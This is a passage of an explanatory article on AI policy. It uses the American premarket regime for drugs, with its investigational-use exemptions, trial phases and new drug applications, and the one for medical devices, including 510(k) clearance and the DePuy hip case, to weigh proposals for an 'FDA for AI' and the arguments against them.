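# Controlling market entry while leaving research free: drugs, medical devices and aircraft as models for AI

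## What does it mean to control sale but leave research free?

In several industries, a company can build and test a product for years without having the right to sell it. An American drug maker can synthesise a new compound, feed it to rats and, under certain conditions, give it to human volunteers. But it breaks the law if it sells the compound to pharmacies without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines and medical devices. Makers of high-risk medical devices and passenger aircraft face similar rules.

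Controlling sale while leaving research free takes two rules. A market gate forbids a company to sell a product, or offer it to the public, until an authority has permitted it. A research permission is the legal exception that lets the company make and test the unapproved product under conditions. Without this exception, no new drug could be approved, because finding out whether a drug is safe enough to sell requires giving it to some people first. Research is "free" here in the sense that the market gate doesn't apply to it, but it still has its own rules, which are strict in medicine.

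Since 2016 lawyers, scientists and, lately, White House officials have argued about whether the sale of artificial intelligence should be controlled in this way, usually under the slogan "an FDA for AI".

### Approval regulation and its neighbours

People often mean different things by controlling sale but leaving research free. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, make the idea more definite by describing what the FDA does to new drugs as approval regulation. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it goes on to some further activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may carry out all, part or none of that activity. This definition combines compulsory testing with a veto but does not mention sale, so a regulator could also apply the veto between one stage of development and the next.

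Many rules require experiments or restrict market entry without combining the two. A disclosure rule can force a company to test its product and hand over the results without giving any official the power to block the product. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since repealed, developers of certain powerful AI models had to report some test results to the government but could release the models whatever the results were. Other rules restrict market entry without basing a regulator's decision on required experiments. Carpenter and Ezell put the European Union's AI Act in this second group because it requires an assessment against standards before anyone deploys a high-risk AI system.

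Liability and recall apply after a product is on sale. In a liability case, a court makes a company pay for harm already done, and the injured person usually has to prove what caused it. In a recall, an agency takes back a product that people are already using. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the American policy research group AI Now Institute, found that the FDA's power to act drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count that points the same way. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. The count covers only one year's drugs and concerns promised studies, not recalls, but it fits the obvious explanation that a company has much less reason to hurry once its drug is approved.

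The two halves of approval regulation also strengthen each other. The FDA can dictate how a company runs a trial because the agency needs the results to decide on approval. The company would usually launch on less evidence than the regulator wants, so the need for approval makes it test more. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, and comparatively little from the agency's decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so in the longer run even a rich firm will need the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. AI Now contrasts this with the fines that technology companies face, which the largest can include in their annual budgets.

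### Six conditions that hold in medicine

None of this works everywhere. Carpenter and Ezell list six things that approval regulation takes for granted in medicine:

1. The product is identifiable. A drug regulator governs a molecule, even more than it governs a firm. The law itself helps by creating categories such as the "investigational new drug".
2. The firms are identifiable. Developing a drug costs a great deal, and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule. Regulators therefore generally know who is working on what.
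3. The risks are measurable. In theory anything could go wrong with a new drug. In practice regulators know where to look for most of the danger (liver damage is the standard example), and they have statistics for estimating how often it happens.
4. Outsiders can see the testing. The sponsor of a drug trial files with the FDA, and hospitals, funding bodies and independent statisticians take part in the work. A secret trial would be hard to run.
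5. Outsiders can see the development and sale of products. Patients want their insurers to pay, and insurers pay for listed products from recognised providers. Some activity escapes at the edges, for instance among sellers of dietary supplements and people who grow their own cannabis as medicine.
6. The structure of the industry supports the other five conditions. The firms are numerous but not too numerous to watch, and doctors and other professions enforce standards of their own.

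Regulation helps create several of these conditions. Drug trials are visible in part because the law made companies register them, so a young industry could fail to meet the conditions today but meet them after some years of rules. Carpenter and Ezell similarly see several places where AI fits badly, but they don't call the fit impossible. On the sixth condition, they suspect that approval regulation works best where a few large firms dominate, though they add that no one has proved it.

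### Models, weights and release

Applying the list to AI requires a few terms. An AI system like the one behind ChatGPT is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, and training one requires a large data centre and a great deal of money.

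A developer can release an AI model to the public in two ways. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and users reach the model over the internet, so the company can monitor use, change the model or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. Both count as release, even if the developer charges nothing. Internal use is the developer's own use of an unreleased model for research, programming or any other purpose, and it can happen before release or instead of it.

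So controlling market entry for AI would mean controlling release. Training and internal use would count as research, unless legislators drew the line elsewhere.

### Who has proposed an "FDA for AI"

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2016) proposed that a federal agency approve certain classes of algorithms before anyone could distribute or sell them. He argued that criminal law and private lawsuits would act too late or reach too little to handle the problems complex algorithms raise. He also thought algorithms were closely comparable to drugs, since regulators had long dealt with products whose workings nobody fully understood. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later called for drug-style trials of algorithms, with set trigger points so that ordinary code would escape heavy review.

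The proposal reached Congress on 16 May 2023, at a Senate hearing on AI (Hendrix, 2023). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry, asked for a new agency that would review systems before release, monitor them in use and recall faulty ones (Fox News, 2023). His written answers describe a regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment" and includes later audits (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023). He gave TechCrunch a more concrete version, in which a company runs a trial, sets out the costs and benefits, then runs another trial, and releases the system at scale only when the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. He complained that companies were making the decision on their own.

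At the same hearing Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also asked for an agency. He wanted it to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which could cover training as well as release. In a paper from the same period, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a government licence for wide deployment and perhaps for development. The AI Now Institute collected these proposals together with *Safe before Sale*, a report by Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Dunlop and Stein admired the FDA for following a product from early design through to monitoring after sale, and thought regulators of large AI models could learn from it.

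AI Now's own report was less enthusiastic. It took no position on whether to create a new agency and called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It concluded that regulators potentially have the most leverage just before a product enters the market, because a company that cannot sell has a strong reason to comply. But it expected controls on market entry to work better for particular applications, where someone can check whether the product does its job, than for the general models they are built on. By the summer of 2024, AI Now thought American rules of this kind were unlikely to come soon.

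On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying a possible executive order on vetting new models. He wanted models released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). He was worried about cybersecurity, particularly with models such as Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon softened the message. In early July Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, rejected the idea outright. His departure had been reported a month before (Constantin, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, 2026). He told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (interview summarised in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

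Krishnan's timing was awkward because, by the same account, the government had only weeks earlier forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and delayed a launch by OpenAI. Officials had in effect used a veto, but this wasn't approval regulation because there was no standing test requirement.

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, joined the calls for FDA-style approval of AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) gave his proposal its widest coverage in English, and *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reported his reasoning at more length. He said on a podcast that nobody can invent a drug and put it on the market without first convincing the FDA, which costs something like a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that much. He guessed that matters would get far worse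 within a year or two. In November he was still arguing for checks before release, as *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* (Loupia, 2026) reported.

### What the opponents say

Krishnan objected to red tape. He said an agency that made a developer hire "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow AI progress. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson had argued the case at greater length in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), which called such proposals a recipe for technological stagnation. They answered Hassett in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026).

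Thierer and Chilson's main objection is that people die while regulators delay approval. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Thierer and Chilson cite estimates, from experts they do not name, that delays with such drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials take the blame when a drug hurts people, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. Delaying an AI model could do even more harm, they argue, because it would hold back work across the whole economy. They also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes laboratory work that would happen under any regime and does not isolate the time that the approval requirement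 adds.

Opponents of premarket approval for AI also argue that a pill has a specific use, whereas a model has countless uses, most of them harmless, and requiring approval would delay them all. They add that startups, university laboratories and open-source developers, unlike large companies, cannot afford compliance departments and long waits. The two sides partly agree about competition. AI Now also thinks the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition among drug makers, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in a concentrated industry, the kind of industry Thierer and Chilson fear.

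Thierer and Chilson's last objection is constitutional. They argue that AI models produce speech, and a rule that makes speakers wait for a licence looks to them like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is made, which American courts seldom allow. They want the government to support voluntary testing, shared standards and quick responses to concrete threats, and to let defenders of computer networks try powerful new models early.

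### Why the split appeals

Many people who worry about AI, including Hinton, do not want to stop it. In the same October interview, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI development will not stop and that its risks are no reason to refuse it, given what it can do for science, medicine and teaching. He wants to shift the burden of proof. Companies now release models and the public finds the faults; he would have companies show someone independent that a model is safe before the public gets it. A market gate would require this without restricting research. Someone with Hinton's views could support that far more easily than a halt to research, and the drug industry shows that a country can have both a strict gate and a great deal of research.

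Controlling sale may even lead to more research. AI Now repeats the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Developers of AI models might likewise learn more about their own products if they had to explain them to a regulator.

The appeal, though, rests on the assumption that the danger begins at release. For drugs, that is roughly true outside the trials. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits on a shelf and hardly anyone would bother to steal it. But an unreleased model is worth stealing, so they ask whether approval should start earlier, with the large training run.

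## How can a drug that may not be sold be given to patients?

American drug law applies well before a drug is first sold, but it requires little of a company in the first years of research. The rules are easiest to understand by following one compound, such as a possible treatment for heart failure, from the laboratory to the pharmacy.

### In the laboratory

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *New drugs* in the U.S. Code, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce until the FDA has approved an application for it. The ban covers shipping as well as selling, so without an exception a company could not even send free samples to a hospital in another state. Under subsection 505(i), the government must exempt drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts, and it may attach conditions.

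While the company works only with cells and animals, it needs no marketing permission and files no application to begin. Under part 312 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application*, it may ship the compound to other laboratories if the label warns against human use. It must take care that the recipient really carries out cell or animal tests, and it must keep records of each shipment for two years. The FDA can withdraw the right to ship if anyone uses the compound for something other than genuine research.

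Many more rules apply once a person takes the drug. The regulations define a clinical investigation as any experiment in which a human being receives a drug, and an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. Almost any use of a drug in people therefore counts as either research or the use of a marketed product. Giving the heart compound to a single patient is legally an experiment, even if the doctor only means to help.

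### The investigational new drug application

Before the first human trial, the company (the "sponsor") files an investigational new drug application, or IND. It contains:

- a plan for the coming year, with the disease, the kinds of trial and the estimated number of patients;
- a protocol for each study, covering who may take part, the doses, and how doctors will watch for harm;
- the results of laboratory and animal tests, with the names of the people who concluded from them that a human trial would be reasonably safe;
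- the drug's composition and how the company makes it;
- any earlier human experience, including withdrawals in other countries for safety reasons;
- a brochure that tells the trial doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug and its risks.

The sponsor then waits 30 days. If the FDA does not object in that time, the IND takes effect and the trial may start without a signed approval. The FDA can also let it start sooner.

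The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already running. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. In a first trial, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers, unqualified doctors, a misleading brochure, or too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can also put a later trial on hold if its design is clearly too poor to meet its aims. During a hold, no new patient may receive the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The sponsor can send a full response, which the FDA must answer within 30 days, but the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees. If the FDA does not impose a hold, its comments on an IND are only advice.

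The sponsor also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the people in the trial and keeps reviewing the study while it runs. The doctors must tell participants that the drug is experimental and get their consent, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research. If the sponsor later wants to raise the dose or enrol many more people, it must first send the change to the FDA and get the board's approval. It may make a change before taking these steps only to remove an immediate danger.

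The public may know nothing about an early trial. The FDA does not disclose that an IND exists unless someone has already made it public, and the federal law requiring companies to register their trials does not cover the first phase. At that stage, the "outsiders" are mainly the regulator, the ethics board and the doctors.

### Starting sooner: Australia and the American reforms of 2026

Australia lets most trials begin without the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), evaluating the data. Under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor takes the plan to a human research ethics committee, which judges its science, safety and ethics. Once the committee and the hospital have agreed, the sponsor notifies the TGA and pays a fee. The TGA can stop a trial later. For some high-risk biological products, it must complete a full evaluation before the trial can begin.

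The scheme saves a step but relies heavily on the ethics committee, which sees the data that one company gives it. The FDA also holds confidential files on rival compounds, so its reviewers may recognise a danger that a committee would miss.

American officials now worry that early trials take longer in the United States than in China. Karim Mikhail, in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), wrote that first-phase trials may take up to two years in the United States and take nine months in China. The comparison may overstate the gap, because it sets the slow end of the American range against a single Chinese figure. The 30-day wait can explain only a small part of the gap. Mikhail says trials are delayed because companies submit too much data for fear of a hold, have only one advisory meeting before filing, and must wait for ethics boards, hospital contracts and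 patients after the IND takes effect.

The reforms match that diagnosis and leave the 30-day rule in place. In June 2026 the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) clarified what manufacturing data a first trial needs, and estimated that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only that data. In September the agency opened a pilot that pairs drug makers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). According to the FDA's announcement (2026), its reviewers will read parts of an application as they become ready, hoping to find problems before the 30 days begin. The pilot took applicants until the end of October, so it has had little time to produce results.

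### What keeps a trial from becoming a sale

A company with an IND in effect can lawfully give an unapproved drug to thousands of people. Part 312 contains several rules to stop the company from treating those people as customers.

The company may not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use being studied, distribute it commercially or test-market it. It may still publish its findings and discuss them with journalists, because the rule is meant to restrict advertising. The package must carry a caution that federal law limits the drug to investigational use. The trial doctors agree in writing to give the drug only to patients under their supervision and not to pass it on to other clinics.

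A sponsor that wants to charge trial participants for a drug needs the FDA's written permission in advance. It must show that the drug could be a significant advance on existing treatments, that the trial's data are essential for approval, and that it could not run the trial without charging because the drug is extraordinarily expensive to supply. Even then, the sponsor may recover only direct costs, such as raw materials and shipping. It cannot charge for its research or for a factory meant for later commercial production. An independent accountant must approve its calculation of the costs.

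To stop companies from keeping a popular drug in trials for years, the regulations forbid them to prolong a study unduly once the results seem sufficient for a marketing application. If a company breaks the rules on promotion or distribution, the FDA can terminate the IND, and the company must end its trials and recover or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. A sponsor therefore cannot lawfully profit from selling the heart compound until the FDA approves it.

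The law used to be less strict. The first national drug law, in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but let companies sell new ones without permission. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the firm had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Congress passed the present Act the next year. Section 505 (U.S. Code's *New drugs*, 2011) dates from 25 June 1938 and at first required companies to show only that a drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within a set period, the company could start selling the drug.

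The 1938 Act also had a research exemption with few conditions, and the thalidomide disaster showed how a company could exploit it. Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, in the United States. While Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the company's application, it supplied more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use. About 20,000 Americans took them, and many did not know that the drug was experimental. In 1962 Congress demanded evidence that drugs work, required the FDA to approve them explicitly where its silence had previously been enough, and tightened the conditions for research, including consent. It also applied the new standard to old drugs. The Fourth Circuit's *USV Pharm. Corp. v. Richardson* (1972) explains that the government had to withdraw earlier approvals if the makers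 could not supply substantial evidence of safety and effectiveness.

### Three phases of trials

Phase 1 is the first use of the drug in people, often healthy volunteers. Doctors raise the dose step by step, watch for side effects and measure what the body does with the drug. In phase 2, patients with the disease take it, usually in a controlled study that compares them with people who receive something else. Phase 3 repeats the comparison in a much larger group to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks and what doctors will need to know to prescribe the drug.

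The patient numbers below come from the regulations. The times and success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group whose 2021 study covered drug development from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Average time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
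| Phase 3 | several hundred to several thousand | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | – | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares shows that about 8 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. About nine in 100 reach the FDA as marketing applications, so the agency refuses very few at the last step. By then companies have abandoned most of the drugs, some for commercial reasons and others because they know the results would not satisfy the FDA. The approval requirement therefore has more effect than the low refusal rate suggests.

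### The application to sell

If phase 3 goes well, the company files a new drug application, or NDA, with full reports of the studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed labelling. The company bears the burden of proof, because the FDA must refuse the application not only if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, but also if they were inadequate or leave too little information to tell.

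The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed for it. The drug must be shown to be safe and effective under the conditions of use in its labelling, such as the disease, the dose and the warnings. The heart compound would therefore be approved only for heart failure, although doctors may prescribe it for other purposes.

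The law gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both agree to a longer period. In practice, the agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, after an initial 60-day check. According to preliminary FDA figures, 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024 won approval in the first round. Companies can try again with more data, which helps explain why the eventual success rate in the table is higher.

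### One trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials, because a useless drug is much less likely to look beneficial by chance in two trials than in one. By the usual statistical standard, the chance is about 2.5 per cent in one trial and 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06 per cent, in two independent trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) give equivalent figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

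Both men were senior FDA officials (Makary was the commissioner), and in their article they announced that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would become the norm. That evidence can come from animal studies, related drugs, patient records or knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. They argue that the calculation assumes the substances tested are inert, whereas modern companies choose their compounds for good biological reasons, and that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. One such trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for a second if, for example, the drug's mechanism was vague or the first trial had measured only a short-term effect.

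In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Makary said that a well-designed single trial can have the same statistical power as two. But power is the chance of detecting a drug that works, and the second trial mainly protected patients from drugs that don't. One trial could protect them equally well if it had to meet a much stricter significance threshold, but Prasad and Makary do not propose one. Good biological reasons to expect a drug to work don't guarantee that it will. About four in ten drugs that enter phase 3 go no further, though not all of them fail for lack of effect.

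The new default changes practice less than it seems. The law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed all the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was the most common number of supporting studies from 2017 onward. He thinks this may bring treatments to patients sooner but worries about the strength of the evidence. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) interviewed former FDA officials who had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. By September 2026 the FDA had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and Mikhail held Prasad's former post.

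### Studies after approval

When a drug is approved on less evidence, more remains to be learned about it afterwards. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes between postmarketing requirements, which are studies a company must carry out by law, and postmarketing commitments, which are studies a company agrees in writing to do although the law does not require them.

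According to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70 per cent) and 307 of 386 open commitments (80 per cent) were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year. These official figures look better than the 26 out of 85 that companies completed within five years for the drugs of 2008, but they don't measure how many companies finish, because an open study can be on schedule before it has enrolled a single patient. Some studies take a very long time. The FDA has published seventeen annual reviews of one old backlog, which contained 1,553 studies at its drug centre alone.

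The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if that evidence fails to support its claimed effect. It must first notify the company and offer it a hearing. The head or acting head of the health department must personally order any immediate suspension, and can do so only if the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health.

### Ways in before full approval

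Some patients cannot wait for the phase 3 results and do not qualify for a trial. Expanded access lets them take the unapproved drug as treatment. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition with no satisfactory alternative, the likely benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials needed for approval. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorize the treatment by telephone, and the doctor or company then has 15 working days to send the paperwork. The FDA cannot order the company to supply the drug. If the company agrees to supply it, it may charge for direct costs and, in larger programmes, some administrative costs.

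Expanded access keeps the safeguards of the IND, including consent, ethics review and the possibility of a clinical hold, but it has no control group. If a patient with heart failure improves, nobody can be sure the drug was responsible. And if many patients could get the drug this way, fewer might be willing to join a trial in which they could get a placebo.

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 goes further. A patient with a life-threatening disease who has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial may ask the company directly for a drug that has completed phase 1 and is still in active development. The company can refuse, as it can under expanded access. The patient must give written consent, but neither the FDA nor an ethics board reviews the request. The Act also limits the FDA's use of the outcome when it later judges the drug, and shields companies and doctors from most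 liability. Patients therefore lose an independent check, and the public may learn less from what happens to them. Patients gain little in return, because the FDA rarely refused access. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had allowed about 99 per cent of expanded access requests over four years.

Accelerated approval, by contrast, puts the drug on sale. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve some drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a benefit, with a later trial to confirm that benefit. For example, tumour shrinkage may be used in place of longer survival. Patients get the drug years earlier, but before a trial has confirmed that it helps them live longer or feel better.

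Later results sometimes support an early approval. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved blood counts. Deaths then fell so sharply that the change is visible in national cancer statistics. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 but failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. The FDA did not withdraw it until 2023. Congress had simplified withdrawal in 2022 and let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

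Regular approvals can also rely on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates.

For very rare diseases, even a small controlled trial may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February on treatments tailored to individual patients, under which the FDA would rely more on a convincing biological account of how the treatment works. In October the FDA followed with a wider plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs. In *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026), one analyst said the plan might leave investors with less of a "guessing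 game" about which drugs will win approval.

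## What may a medical device maker do before clearance, and what does clearance prove?

The maker of a new medical device usually has to show only that the device resembles one already on sale, whereas a drug maker must show that a new drug works. American law requires full review only for the small group of devices that could do the most harm, and it places fewer requirements on researchers when a study carries little risk.

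### Three classes and four routes to market

Until 1976 companies could sell most new devices without the FDA's permission. More than two million American women used the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive of the early 1970s that caused serious infections and some deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices by risk. Class I holds the simplest products, such as bandages and tongue depressors. Class II covers moderate risks, and Class III covers high-risk products such as heart valves. PolicyRisk's *FDA Medical Device Classifications* gives the shares of devices in the three classes as about 47, 43 and 10 per cent.

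Most Class I devices are exempt from review before sale, but their makers register with the FDA and follow general rules on manufacturing and labelling. In 2017 the FDA, at Congress's direction, also exempted several hundred types of Class II device, although Medtech Insight, in *5 Figures On 510(k) Exemptions*, expected this to save less work than one would expect from the number of exemptions.

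Most other Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a lawfully marketed device, called the predicate. Laboratory tests of strength, electrical safety or accuracy are often enough, and only a small share of applications need a trial in people.

The 1976 law automatically put a device with no predicate into Class III, however harmless it was. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to let the FDA move such devices to a lower class, according to RAPS teaching material. At first a company could ask for a De Novo decision only after the FDA had refused its 510(k), but since 2012 it has been able to apply directly. The company must show that general rules, alone or with special rules for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA agrees, the device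 can serve as a predicate for others.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the closest equivalent to a new drug application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2012), PMA requires clinical studies and reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA may also ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the application in public.

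The authorization counts below are for 2025 and come from Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report Medical Device Regulatory Activities*. They are approximate because the consultancy got them by searching the FDA's databases.

| Route | Main evidence | FDA's time goal | Authorized in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | None before sale | None | Not counted |
| 510(k) | Comparison with a predicate, mostly through laboratory tests | 90 days | 3,238 |
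| De Novo | Evidence that the device is safe and effective under the rules for its type, often including a clinical study | 150 days | 27 |
| PMA | Clinical trials and manufacturing data | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel | 41 |

About 98 per cent of the devices that went through one of the three reviews therefore came in by comparison with an older product.

The goals count only the days the application is with the FDA, not the time the company takes to answer questions. By the end of June 2026, the FDA had decided 73 of the PMAs and major supplements filed in fiscal year 2025, 71 of them on time, according to its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). The FDA and industry also share goals for the total time, including the company's. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that these goals were missed for the PMAs of 2023 and the 510(k)s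 of 2024. *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a guide to the agreed goals by the consultancy Innolitics, advises companies to plan on about four months for a 510(k). The total goal for a PMA is 285 days.

### Testing an unapproved device

A device maker may design a product, build prototypes and test them on the bench or on animals without the FDA's permission. It may also show the device at a trade fair while its 510(k) is pending, as long as it takes no orders.

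Testing on people comes under the investigational device exemption, or IDE. An IDE lets a company ship an unapproved device for a study and exempts the company from most of the rules for commercial products, but not from the design control rules. How much permission the company needs depends on the risk to participants.

A study poses a significant risk if, for example, the device supports life or is an implant that could seriously harm the patient. For such a study, the company must apply to the FDA and to an institutional review board, the same kind of ethics committee that reviews drug trials. It has to give reasons to believe that the benefits and the knowledge gained outweigh the risks, that the study is scientifically sound and that the device will work. As with a drug, the study may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

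If the risk is not significant, the company needs approval only from the ethics board. It explains to the board why it considers the risk low. Once the board agrees and approves the study, the law treats the company as if it had an IDE, even though it never files an application with the FDA. The company must still obtain consent, monitor the study and label the device as investigational. Similar devices can fall into different risk categories. The FDA's guidance treats contact lenses for daytime wear as low risk and lenses for overnight wear as significant risk, because sleeping in a lens raises the danger of infection.

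The IDE rules exempt some studies, including tests of consumer preference for a device already on the market and studies of some non-invasive diagnostic products whose results doctors confirm by an established method. A study of a program that reads X-rays in the background while radiologists rely on their own judgement can qualify. The IDE rules don't require exempt studies to get permission from the FDA or a review board, but separate rules on human research often still require the board's approval.

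By contrast, giving almost any unapproved drug compound to even one volunteer requires a filing with the FDA. Devices vary more than drugs in how they touch the body, and some don't touch it at all, so a single rule would either burden harmless studies or let dangerous ones through. The graded system is weakest at the first judgement about risk, which the company makes and a review board checks. If the board thinks the company has underrated the danger, the company must go to the FDA, and the FDA can overrule both.

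The rules against disguised selling resemble those for drugs but are looser on price. A device company may charge enough to recover its research, development and manufacturing costs, not only the direct costs of supply.

### A hip with 95 ancestors

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness, in which case data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market in the same way. Small differences between successive devices can therefore add up to a large one without any of the devices having been tested in a clinical trial.

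The ASR XL, an artificial hip from the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, shows how this happens. It had a large metal ball that moved in a metal cup, and it went on sale in the United States in 2005. DePuy had not run a clinical trial of the complete hip. It relied on comparison with hips already on the market, whose makers had done the same with earlier ones. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced these links back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 different cups. The earliest were designs from before 1976, which the FDA had never reviewed. Surgeons had largely given up the early metal-on-metal hips because too many came loose.

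The ASR's cup was also shallower than usual, and in many patients the ball wore against the cup's rim and shed metal into the surrounding tissue. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the hip that August, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires a PMA. However, the 1976 law let types of Class III device already on sale keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications, which took decades for many types. The Government Accountability Office counted 228 Class III devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. The FDA did not require PMAs for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. The ASR is therefore a worst case for the comparison method, because Congress had meant this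 kind of implant to get a stricter review.

A recall does not necessarily end a chain of predicates either. A device that the FDA or a court has forced off the market cannot be a predicate, but one that its maker withdrew voluntarily can. In 1998 the FDA cleared Ethicon's TVT, a sling for urinary incontinence, by comparison with Boston Scientific's ProteGen, a rival mesh sling. Boston Scientific withdrew the ProteGen in 1999, but the TVT stayed on sale and became a predicate for later slings. The TVT also did much better than the ProteGen in clinical studies, so a predicate's performance, good or bad, doesn't establish how well a device cleared by comparison with it will perform.

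### What critics and defenders make of clearance

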